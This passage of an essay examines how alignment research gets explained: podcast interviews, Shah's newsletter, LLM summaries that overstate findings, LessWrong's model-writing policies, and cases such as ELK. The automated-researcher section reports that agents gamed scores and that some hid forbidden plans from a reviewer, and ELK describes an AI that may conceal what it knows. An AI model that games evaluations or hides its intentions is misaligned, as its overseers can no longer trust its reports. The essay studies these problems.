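Anthropic chose all these critics and gave Nanda an early draft. It deserves credit for publishing their doubts, but it may have left out people who reject the comparison altogether. Most readers will also see the doubts, if at all, by following a link in a post from which they have already learned to think of a workspace.

The comparison soon spread. Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello, who host a law firm's podcast on AI, called their episode on the paper *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), written three and a half weeks after the announcement, reported that the J-space has all five properties that Gurnee and colleagues had looked for. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, does more to check the work by reproducing a small example on an open model and comparing the lens with older tools.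 Its writer also says that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

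## Interviews and newsletters: the explainer asks, the originator answers

Dehaene and Naccache questioned a coauthor of Anthropic's paper for weeks, but readers mostly saw only the result. In an interview, readers can follow the questions too. Daniel Filan hosts AXRP, a podcast on alignment research that publishes full transcripts. In 2021 he interviewed Vanessa Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism, a few months after she and Appel published their first posts on it.

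### Questions that bring out a missing step

When Kosoy remarked that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, Filan asked why, and she gave two reasons. First, an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. Second, the agent has to calculate with every hypothesis it considers, so it must be more complex than any of them, and none of them can be a perfect model of it. Unlike Larsen's later argument, the second reason holds even though a program can print its own source code, because having the code doesn't give the agent time to run it alongside all the rival hypotheses.

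Filan then asked why an ordinary Bayesian couldn't average over one of Kosoy's sets of probability distributions. Kosoy answered with the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit of an endless sequence is 0 and the odd ones are unknown. Any average the agent can work with still makes definite predictions about the odd bits, whereas a set can leave them open. With an average, the agent treats it as certain that those bits follow some rule it could compute, which may be false. Kosoy swapped "odd" and "even" halfway through, and nobody corrected the transcript. Filan restated the example correctly in his next question, which would help a careful reader.

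The longest exchange concerned a variant of Newcomb's problem that defeats Kosoy's Nirvana trick, which gives the agent infinite reward if a prediction is wrong. In this variant, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never sees that box full and nothing shows that the prediction was wrong.

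Kosoy suggested adding randomness to the agent's actions. Filan didn't see how that would help, because the predictor would still leave the box empty. Kosoy described a biased coin that sometimes reverses the agent's choice. "Sorry, I guess I'm missing something," he said, since a reversal seemed to confirm the wrong prediction. She explained only then that the coin also affects whether the box is full, so the agent will sometimes see a full box that the predictor meant to leave empty, and its choice will test the prediction.

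Filan also kept checking his own understanding. He summarised the theory as promising two things, a way to cope with worlds the agent can't describe and a way to handle predictors, and asked if that was fair. Kosoy said the second was really a special case of the first. She could correct him on the spot, and readers see both his summary and her correction, as they do in Nguyen's account of Christiano's agenda. Some of his questions required knowledge of the field. When Kosoy presented her theory as the first fully formal one that recommends taking only the closed box, he pointed out that evidential decision theory, an older approach, recommends it too. She agreed, and explained that the older theory fails on other puzzles.

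Kosoy also told listeners about work she hadn't published yet. She could replace the infinite reward by treating a wrong prediction as an event with an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinite, so that event is never the agent's worst case.

A year later, in the comments on Abram Demski's advertisement for an explainer, one reader thought the episode was the first thing about the theory that they hadn't given up on. Another had copied out a paragraph they found especially enlightening. These are two people's recollections, and sticking with an explanation doesn't mean being able to use the theory. A third commenter grouped the episode with explanations that convey the main idea but are very informal.

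### A second interview

In 2022 Kosoy returned to discuss a harder extension of the theory, in which the agent is part of the physical world it reasons about. Before the interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked people what they wanted to know. He thought many were putting off reading the posts because they looked "a bit mathy" and the benefit wasn't clear.

He asked about averaging again, this time with his own example of an agent that believes the odd bits are fair coin tosses when only a third of them are 1. Kosoy answered that such an agent can fail to learn the even bits too, even though they follow a simple rule. She hadn't said this in 2021, and it makes the danger of averaging much clearer.

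Neither of them worked through why, but a small example shows it. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses. One correctly holds that even bits are always 0, but wrongly that nine in ten odd bits are 1. The other treats every bit as a fair coin toss. A typical run of six bits has three 0s in the even places, and one 1 and two 0s in the odd places. The first hypothesis gives the run a probability of

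0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009,

and the second gives it 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Each such run multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 1.7, and after 60 bits they are about 250 to 1. The agent becomes nearly certain that the even bits are random without ever having seen one that wasn't 0.

This happens only because the two hypotheses disagree about the odd bits. If both had treated them as fair coins, as Filan's example suggests, the odd bits would have favoured neither, and the agent would have learned the even ones. Kosoy's answer depended on that disagreement, which she would have had to state in a written proof. In conversation, Filan accepted the answer and moved on.

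The second interview showed the theory's limits more clearly. Filan went through topics he associated with the problem and asked whether the new work would help with each. Kosoy said it would help with agents whose picture of the world includes themselves. She thought it added nothing on uncertainty about mathematical facts, which her earlier work already addressed to some extent, and wasn't really needed for games in which players can read each other's source code. Questions like these could have caught Nguyen's mistake about the scope of Christiano's agenda.

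The transcripts run to roughly 11,000 and 16,000 words, or about three hours in total at an ordinary speaking pace. If Kosoy prepared for as long as she spoke, the two episodes took her about six hours, whereas Wentworth spent two months explaining one post. Filan presumably spent much longer than his guest, since he had to read the posts closely enough to find the gaps.

Interviews convey mathematics poorly. Kosoy declined to define one term formally and dismissed part of the construction as a technicality, and Filan referred listeners to the posts for the rest. Filan gets an expert to supply missing steps, as an interviewer does in cognitive task analysis, but nobody then turns the answers into an ordered text for the expert to correct. Transcripts are also hard to consult later. The 2022 transcript has headings but the 2021 one has none, which may be why one reader copied out a paragraph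 they wanted to return to.

### A summary and a separate opinion

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter required much less work from each originator and covered many more of them. It began at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley where Shah was a PhD student. Somebody at a seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers, and Shah volunteered to do it all because he already kept such a list. After circulating the newsletter internally for almost two months, he opened it to the public in April 2018.

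Each main item in the Alignment Newsletter had a summary and a separate opinion. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) called the opinions probably the key feature. He argued that people write papers about ideas they think are important, so even honest authors lean towards the positive, and a researcher who didn't do the work can help others judge how much it matters. His argument for a separate explainer applies even when originators write well. He worried that his own posts lacked this outside view.

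He mainly hoped the newsletter would help researchers follow work outside their specialities. He also thought it might help newcomers without a mentor, and that it was good for the field's reputation and his own. But he was quite unsure about the benefits. He received comments on the content only once every three or four weeks, and most of the subscribers he sampled were strangers whose interest he couldn't explain. He thought it implausible that summaries might give people an illusion of understanding, but the experiments on how badly people judge their own explanations give him less reason to rule it out.

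An issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* took 15 to 20 hours of work. About 450 people opened each one, so saving each of them three minutes was more than enough to make up for that time. Even if we count only the 100 to 200 people Shah thought might be working on AI safety and strategy, each had to save 6 to 12 minutes, which isn't much for a summary of several papers. Two years later, the audience had grown (Shah, 2021, *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*).

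| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share opening an issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share clicking a link | 10–15% | 4% |
| People clicking a link (calculated) | About 90–130 | About 100 |

Twice as many people opened each issue as before, but about the same number clicked through to an original. Shah was covering fewer items by then, so there were fewer links to click. His summaries had also changed. Early ones were mostly "advertisements", which told researchers whether a paper was worth reading. Later ones were more often "explanations", which gave the key insight, with examples and definitions, so that people didn't need to read the paper. Most people who opened an issue probably saw only Shah's version, and a mistake in it would have reached much of the field at once.

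### How authors could object

In 2019 a reader told Shah that they would be more inclined to comment if they could correct a summary before it went out by email. Shah said he would think about how to arrange this, and by 2020 he was posting planned summaries and opinions as comments under the original posts, including Nguyen's. An author could check a paragraph or two in minutes and object where readers of the original would see it. If an author said nothing, readers could not tell whether the author agreed or had never noticed the comment, and they had the same difficulty with the sentences Christiano left alone.

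Shah also avoided strong criticism in public. He expected that talking to the authors would improve his opinion of their work about 90% of the time, because they had more intuition for why it might be useful than they had written down. But Shah had also noted that authors are biased towards their own ideas, so some of the improvement may have come from persuasion. He kept his harsher judgements for a version that only CHAI received, so public readers could mistake a polite summary for approval.

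The newsletter was weakest on the results that most needed explaining. Shah often skipped good work on the theory of rational agents because he found it hard to understand. He did summarize infra-Bayesianism, but the commenter who found Filan's episode informal said the same of the summary. In 2021 Shah also warned that he was choosing papers partly by how well they fitted his own view of alignment, so the newsletter no longer gave as good an overview of the field.

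Shah's newsletter was easier to search than a podcast because he put every summary into a public spreadsheet. He suggested thinking of the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to the spreadsheet. A reader who came across an interesting paper could look it up there before deciding whether to read it. Shah consulted the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought about a paper.

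### Explainers leave too

Shah's figures suggest that explainers also want to get on to their next project, though arguments for handing explanation to specialists often assume that only originators do. In its first year the newsletter took him 700 to 800 hours, including 300 to 400 hours of reading and summarising that he would not otherwise have done. He had spent about as much time on two of his research projects combined.

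As Shah learned the field, more of his work on the newsletter was purely for other people. At first he wanted to read and summarise many papers for his own benefit, so only 4 or 5 of the roughly 15 hours he spent on an issue were time he wouldn't have spent anyway. A year later, he was less keen to read so much, and that figure had risen to 8 to 10 hours. Keer suggested that people explain best just after learning something, and Shah's experience suggests that explaining also takes the least extra time then.

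Shah tried to share the work of writing the newsletter. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the team had grown to eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, with a formal application process and a separate publisher. Shah found the new contributors even easier to train than he had expected, and the newsletter became weekly again. But by April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped writing summaries, and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah considered the scheme a success, but continuing it would have required recruiting again from time to time. He decided not to because he now wanted a newsletter about his own views.

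He had also tried to guard against losing interest. When he started, he privately resolved to continue for at least six months, and by 2019 he was always committed to three more, because he thought a project's quality shouldn't vary with one person's motivation. According to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, he kept running it after becoming a researcher at DeepMind. In the summer of 2022 he apologised for a gap of several months, writing that he had been busy and a bit tired of the newsletter. He meant to resume, though not necessarily every week. As of April 2026, the latest issue in the audio edition, which Robert Miles recorded, was still number 173, from 21 July 2022.

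Shah was posting Google DeepMind's research on LessWrong in 2025, including its approach to the safety of advanced AI and a method for making its Gemini model less prone to flattery. He has answered an interviewer's questions about this work on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, and someone posted the transcript on LessWrong. Appel had also moved into research, as Wentworth expected adjunct distillers to do. If distillers' own research is valuable, an hour of their time may be worth almost as much as an originator's, and *w* would be closer to 1 in the invented example of costs.

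Some people keep explaining after they leave a newsletter or take on demanding work. Dan Hendrycks, one of Shah's first contributors, has written another newsletter, on machine learning safety. Issues of it appear on the LessWrong page *Newsletters*, by Multicore and Shah. Shah had named Import AI, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as another newsletter that succeeded partly because of its opinions. It was still running in 2025, when Clark used *Import AI 421* to discuss a paper on the technical means of slowing or stopping AI progress.

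## Language models as explainers

Shah and his contributors stopped summarising papers once other work took up their time. A language model can keep explaining papers for as long as somebody runs it. It can also answer an individual reader's question, and try again if the reader still doesn't understand, which a newsletter or video can't do. But its explanation may be fluent, confident and wrong. This risk is probably greatest for new or obscure work, because the model's training data contain little correct writing about it.

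*LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, reports that 81% of 816 academic authors in a 2024 survey had used a language model in some part of their work.

Models also change the terms in Olah and Carter's formula. A human explainer spends the effort *a* once, and all the readers share the result. A model that writes a fresh answer for each reader brings *a* close to zero, but every answer then needs its own check. If each reader spends effort *c* on that check, the total is (*b* + *c*)*N*. If 200 readers each spend ten minutes comparing an answer with the paper, they spend 33 hours in total. An originator could check one shared explanation for all of them in an hour, and would do it better. Many readers asked the model because they couldn't follow the paper, so they won't check its answer at all.

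### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overstate what they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

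- described a whole category of people or things, without a number or a word such as "many";
- reported a finding in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied;
- recommended an action.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, at either of two strengths, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

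Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, for four of the models tested in March 2025.

| Model | Asked only to summarise | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, helped in the models that allowed it.

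Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that medical experts wrote for other experts. The experts' summaries were not reliably broader than the articles, while the models' were "nearly five times more likely" to contain a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee slightly oversold this result in their abstract, because the figure is a ratio of odds and most readers will take it for a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many. They also report an odds ratio of 39 for LLaMA 3.3, but 89 of its summaries had broad conclusions against 20 of the abstracts, about four and a half times as many.

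They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested, produced 40 broad conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The method also carries over only partly to alignment, because it classifies the wording of a conclusion without checking whether the conclusion is true. Theorems are normally stated in the present tense, so it would classify even a faithful summary of Wentworth and Lorell's results as broad. It suits experiments better, and would flag a summary that reduced Olsson and colleagues' evidence of varying strength to "induction heads cause in-context learning".

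*Not too long do read* (2025) evaluated very short, or "extreme", machine-written summaries of scientific papers. It found that their length varied widely, that models sometimes reproduced text memorised in training, and that the summaries could be harder to read than the abstracts. eLife's editors, by contrast, made their digests several school grades easier to read. The evaluation concluded that people must supervise and check such machine-written summaries.

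### Glossaries that the author approves

LessWrong tried having authors check a language model's explanations once for all their readers. *JargonBot Beta Test*, by a member of the forum's team, announced the feature, a glossary drafted by the model. When an established author saved a draft, the model picked out terms that readers might not know, explained each one and predicted which were worth including. Readers saw an explanation only after the author had approved or edited it, with a label showing whether a person, a model or both had written it. The team soon switched off the automatic step because some people kept private writing in their drafts and wouldn't want it sent to Claude. Authors could still request terms by pressing a button.

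This is a small version of an author check. An author can approve or correct a two-sentence definition in seconds, whereas Christiano stopped partway through Nguyen's account. The definition also applies to only one text, so it can give the meaning that text's author intends. That would help with "inner alignment", a term researchers use in several senses.

But the author also decides which terms readers see explained, and people who know a subject are poor judges of what others find hard. The developer worried that authors would approve too few terms for moderately experienced readers. Readers could choose to see the unapproved explanations too, after a warning that called them "AI slop". The readers who need the most help therefore have to use explanations that nobody has checked.

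The developer demonstrated the feature on Kosoy's post about infra-Bayesian physicalism, and warned that Kosoy had not yet confirmed the first definition and that it might be wrong. A reader who needed the definition could not tell whether it was correct.

The developer thought models at the time were good at explaining simple things and poor at showing how large ideas fit together, but that within about six months they might be able to explain what infra-Bayesianism is for. Kosoy thought even Demski had got that partly wrong. Gelb's main improvement was to change the order in which the ideas were introduced, which definitions can't do.

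Such help would also be useful to the forum's staff. The developer needed 5 to 10 hours to understand an important technical post well enough to recommend it to the 30,000 people on a mailing list. By Olah and Carter's formula, saving each recipient one second would make up for eight of those hours, but the developer doubted that most recipients would benefit much from such posts.

Oderinwale proposes reusing explanations so that they take less work to produce. The essay describes a system called "cognitive compilers", in which researchers would cite and embed one another's interactive diagrams, as programmers reuse code, and readers would add notes and keep the text up to date, as on a wiki. Oderinwale admits that readers may not take part. Most papers on alphaXiv, a site built for commenting on research papers, have no comments.

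According to Oderinwale, each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. Models can now do some of the web developer's work. LessWrong's newer editor lets authors put interactive diagrams into their posts, and a staff member had Claude write the one in the announcement. Used like this, a model does part of a distiller's job, and the distiller is still responsible for the rest.

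### Who answers for the text

LessWrong's first rule for whole posts written by models, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required authors to vouch for everything in them and to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. As a rough guide, authors were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word explanation. An hour is enough to read the explanation several times but not to learn whether its account of a research agenda is right, since even Nguyen's four weeks were not enough for that.

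The rule also banned the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators found that this in effect banned machine-written text, and they enforced the ban mostly on newcomers. A later post, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, replaced the rule. Authors must now put machine-written text in visibly labelled blocks that can name the model. This covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text by a person that a model substantially rewrote. Text that a model only lightly edited doesn't need a label, and neither do facts or examples that the author found with a model's help, as long as the author writes them up.

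The moderators' reason was that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim should not have to answer that they didn't write the sentence and, on reflection, don't believe it. A model that rewrites an author's draft can cause the same problem by adding a qualifier or swapping a word, which may change the meaning without the author noticing.

Christiano's corrections to Nguyen were useful because Nguyen had written down what she really thought, and others probably thought it too. A language model can write a mistaken explanation of an agenda in seconds, but people may not make the same mistake, so correcting it might help nobody.

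Neel Nanda objected to the new rule. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He thought he would have to label several of his most widely read posts as machine-written, and that readers would then ignore them. He suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a piece as if they had written every word. One moderator replied that people, including experienced users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they could truthfully say this. But the moderators told Nanda his posts were fine, since he had supplied the content and their detection software had found no sign of machine writing.

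### Results that an AI system produced

The rules assume that a person had the idea and a model may have written the text, but in some research the model now has the idea too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

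For each fault, five agents worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score on several tests, and then started again. Chen and colleagues pooled 1,601 methods from all their runs. The best ones also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

Each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before training began. The paper gave the motivation, at least five references, the training objective as an equation, the data and the settings. Another instance of Opus 4.8 then compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. After approval, the paper was frozen so the agent could not invent better reasons after seeing the result.

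Human authors seldom have their text compared so strictly with their work. But the comparison shows only that the description matches the code, and a person could read an accurate and complete description without understanding it. The same model also writes and checks the text, so it may approve a passage that only a model would find clear. And because each paper comes before the result, it explains why the agent expected a method to work, which may not be why the method worked.

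Chen and colleagues print two write-ups side by side, one of the best human proposal for deception and one of the best automated method. Both use the same idea. The trainer records how the model answers a plain question, then trains it to give the same answer when somebody presses it to lie. The title of the human proposal describes this in ordinary words. The agent that devised the automated method called it "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing" and described it as "a truth-value-gated consistency adapter".

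The agent's addition is easy enough to explain. It planted a false statement in a passage and trained the model to correct it, then planted a true statement in an otherwise identical passage and trained the model to accept it. The two examples differ only in whether the statement is true, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything it reads. The human proposal had a similar safeguard. This comparison covers only one pair of proposals, and the human researchers were allowed to use AI assistants for their write-ups, so it is weak evidence about machine prose in general.

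The agents' methods also grew more complicated during each search, according to ratings by another model, Claude Sonnet 5. More complicated methods scored higher, but largely because they came later. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so some of the added parts may do nothing. Anyone teaching the deception method would first have to do research to find out which parts matter.

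General readers were more likely to encounter the work through Anthropic's plain-language post, which reports that Claude improved the models on all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". The technical paper reports that scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capabilities check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points, and Chen and colleagues write that it rules out only a collapse.

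The post also says that the automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The first number averages several runs, and in each run the agents could make many attempts and keep the best. The second averages six people's proposals, which they had no chance to revise. When the post compares the best method with the best human proposal, Claude's lead is only 20%. Anthropic's research blog carries the technical report under a broader title, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The models Peters and Chin-Yee studied had broadened claims in much the same way.

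### Who the originator is

People chose the faults, the tests and the rules, and the agents chose the methods. The agents borrowed heavily from published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique from 2023. People also set the problem in an earlier Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. There, agents had to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and they proposed the ideas and ran the experiments.

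Being able to answer questions matters more to an explainer than deserving the credit. Christiano could tell Nguyen that he no longer believed something he had written, and Wentworth could warn his reviewers that a proof sketch was wrong. An agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment starts every attempt in a new session, with only a file of notes on what it has tried and how it scored. A reader can question another copy of the model, but that copy also has only the written record to work from. Everyone who explains these methods, including the people who ran the experiment, is therefore in much the same position as an independent distiller.

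Agents may also mislead on purpose in the written record. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One planned to defend training data that imitated a test by calling it a generic pattern. None of these eight methods came near the top of its ranking, and the researchers found them partly because the agents had written out their intentions in their reasoning, which a more determined agent might not do.

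Honest agents can mislead people too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned with vaguer tasks, where people can't easily judge an answer. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks, and in their study a test score would expose a bad method however well the agent had described it. On vaguer questions, such as whether an argument for an AI system's safety is sound, people have to rely mostly on the explanation.

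### Whether specialists are still needed

One could argue that alignment research no longer needs specialist explainers, who are scarce and slow and tend to leave. A model can explain a paper on the day it appears and adapt the explanation to what each reader already knows. It is also cheap, as Chen and colleagues put an hour of an agent's work at about $4, compared with the $150 they paid their human researchers. Complaints about accuracy may soon fade, since the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are already obsolete.

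The main reply is that somebody has to notice the errors, and readers who needed the explanation usually can't. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones won't necessarily be easier to find. The developer of LessWrong's glossary was more worried about future models, whose text nobody would dismiss but which might be wrong in subtle ways. This is a reason to keep people who understand the work well enough to check an explanation, even if they don't write it.

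Somebody also has to choose what is worth explaining. At 15 minutes each, the agents' 1,601 short papers would take a person about 400 hours to read. Ranking them by score identifies the methods that worked best, but those don't always contain an idea worth teaching. Readers face a similar difficulty when they question a model, because they can only ask about what they know they don't understand. Nguyen thought that amplification was a form of self-play and had no reason to ask whether it was. Filan's questions to Kosoy were productive partly because he knew where a theory like hers was likely to have gaps.

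The claim that only people can supply a new idea or a better notation is harder to defend. Elhage and colleagues' rewritten equations for attention show what an explainer can add, and Chen and colleagues' agents mostly followed the existing literature. But when the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged to be novel, the novelty rating of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human proposals. Those ratings came from a model, and the new method did worse than the old one in open-ended tests of sycophancy, though a novel method for another fault did much better. These results don't test whether a model can invent a good notation, but they give little reason to assume that it can't.

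If a model had done all the writing, filming and editing for the infra-Bayesianism videos, Parker's team would still have needed the 400 hours it spent understanding the theory before it could vouch for the result. A model that also taught the team the theory could have saved far more time, but a mistake in its teaching would have gone into the videos, and the team would have been less able to catch it.

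## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Parker's team spent 400 hours learning infra-Bayesianism before it could vouch for an explanation, while Anthropic explained its global workspace result on the day the paper came out. The difference could come from the kind of result, the people involved or luck. Three shorter cases make the comparison a little less lopsided. They concern a theory about the order in which things happen, a branch of statistics from outside alignment research, and an open problem.

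### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant published his theory of finite factored sets on LessWrong in May 2021. It gives a way to work out from data alone which of two things came first. Suppose two bits, *X* and *Y*, come out as 00 in 1% of cases, 01 in 9%, 10 in 81% and 11 in 9%. The bits are related, but researchers using Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the usual tool, normally couldn't tell whether *X* affects *Y*, *Y* affects *X* or something else affects both. Garrabrant also considers properties that nobody listed, such as *Z*, whether the two bits differ. They differ 90% of the time whatever *X* is, so *X* and *Z* are independent, and together they determine *Y*. The "history" of *Y* is therefore both *X* and *Z*, while the history of *X* is only *X*. Because *Y*'s history contains all of *X*'s and more, *X* comes before *Y*.

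Filan interviewed Garrabrant a month later for AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). In March 2022, Kehrenberg tried the theory on textbook cases in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* because there was "little secondary literature", and warned that the exercise used none of the theory's more exciting properties. Magdalena Wache's explanation in pictures, which includes the two-bit example, came out in December 2022, almost 19 months after Garrabrant's post. According to LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, hers takes 12 minutes to read and has 174 points from readers, while his takes 24 minutes and has 148.

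Wache wrote her post in a workshop that Wentworth led at SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and Garrabrant and others gave her feedback. She drew outcomes as coloured shapes and set exercises, but left out conditional orthogonality, the definition the central theorem depends on. She still recommended the edited transcript of a talk by Garrabrant as the best entry point. The moderator who promoted her post found the pictures less helpful towards the end and wasn't sure about the emphasis on causes rather than time; Garrabrant's paper has "Temporal Inference" in its title. The LessWrong series *Finite Factored Sets* now includes Wache's post, Kehrenberg's and the interview alongside Garrabrant's own.

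### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, set out the main results of singular learning theory in a 2009 book. He worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings compute the same function. Classical statistics assumes instead that changing a model's parameters always changes its predictions.

His central formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Let *L* be the average error per data point in some region of settings, and λ a number called the learning coefficient. Leaving out smaller terms, a learner with *n* data points prefers the region with the lowest

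*nL* + λ log *n*.

In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change makes the error worse. If a model has ten parameters and all of them matter, λ is 5. If two make no difference, it is 4. Suppose a solution with λ = 4 has 0.01 more error per data point than one with λ = 5. With 100 data points, its extra error totals 1, while the penalty for the other solution's extra complexity is 4.6, so the learner picks the simpler one. With 1,000 data points, the figures are 10 and 6.9, so it picks the more accurate one. The classical formula sets λ to 5 for both solutions, so it could distinguish them only by accuracy.

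In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), the Melbourne mathematician describes how the theory reached alignment research. He opened Watanabe's book, thought it couldn't be true and put it away, but later came back to it. When Alexander Oldenziel emailed to ask whether the theory could help with alignment, Murfet missed the first message and answered no to a later one. He changed his mind after reading more about the alignment problem, and by mid-2023 he had sketched a way to study how structures form inside a network during training. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Murfet's students developed the sketch into a research agenda called developmental interpretability. A year later, Murfet's group had found distinct stages in the training of a language model with three million parameters, but he said it was still unclear whether the jumps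 the theory predicts matter in very large models.

Murfet's former student Carroll (2023) wrote the main explanation, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts based on his master's thesis and funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. The posts appeared in June, around a two-week summit that Lin (2023) announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. Murfet was Carroll's "supervisor and editor-in-chief". The acknowledgements don't mention Watanabe. Carroll told readers that the theorems were proven but that their bearing on modern deep learning and alignment was speculative. One reader asked what the theory added to a much simpler argument about counting parameter settings. Another thought Carroll's picture of classical theory, in which complexity depends on the number of parameters, was a bit of a strawman, because a central part of that theory already counts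 the behaviours a model can produce instead.

*Learn about SLT*, a reading list from the research organisation Timaeus, now directs newcomers first to a dialogue that Olli Järviniemi published in July 2024, and those who want the theory to Carroll's writing. According to Gradient Institute's page *Liam Carroll*, he has since co-authored papers on how models develop in stages, and he works on AI safety at the institute with joint funding from Timaeus.

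### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, presented a problem instead of a result. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people can get an AI to tell them what it knows. In their main example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, and people judge its plans by the camera pictures it predicts. A thief could fool them by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the AI might know. Researchers could add a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, and train it on cases where people know the right answer. But in those cases, a reporter that says what the AI knows would give the same answers as one that says what a person watching the screen would believe, so training does not favor the honest one.

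Two of the report's three writers had explained Christiano's ideas before. Ajeya Cotra had summarised iterated amplification, and Mark Xu was Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller. They also had an illustrator. ARC called the report the clearest way to understand its work and spent December answering questions, "no matter how basic or confused". It then held a contest for solutions, and in the first round it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them.

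Outsiders explained the problem too. Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* for general readers, and Alexandre Variengien, in *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* (2022), turned the vault into a king's cave full of gold that magpies keep stealing. Another outsider, prompted by a distillation contest, cut the 50-page report to less than a fifth of its length. The writer admitted being unsure about the passage on a technique called imitative generalisation, and a reader got stuck there. The summary also reverses a detail. It first treats a reporter that relies on the last steps of the AI's reasoning as suspicious, but in its account of the contest, entrants want reporters to rely more on such "downstream" steps. AISafety.info's *What is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)?* describes ARC's report and links to this summary.

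### Nine cases side by side

The table takes, for each case, the explanation that people most clearly recommended to newcomers.

| Case | Explanation | Time after the result | Writer's relation to the originator | Author check | Errors found | What the writer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Cotra's summary (2018) | Unclear; the idea grew over many posts | Outsider, published on Christiano's blog | No detailed check on record | Assumed a nearly human first model; never corrected | Co-wrote ARC's report with Christiano |
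| Infra-Bayesianism | Gelb's series (2025) | Almost 5 years | Independent, but could consult both originators | Discussions with both, who now recommend it | One technical slip, which a reader noticed | Unknown |
| Natural abstractions | Chan, Lang and Jenner's review (2023); since 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's paper | About a year | Outsiders who met Wentworth | He saw a draft | None serious; the reviewers found gaps in the theory | Chan wrote more explanations |
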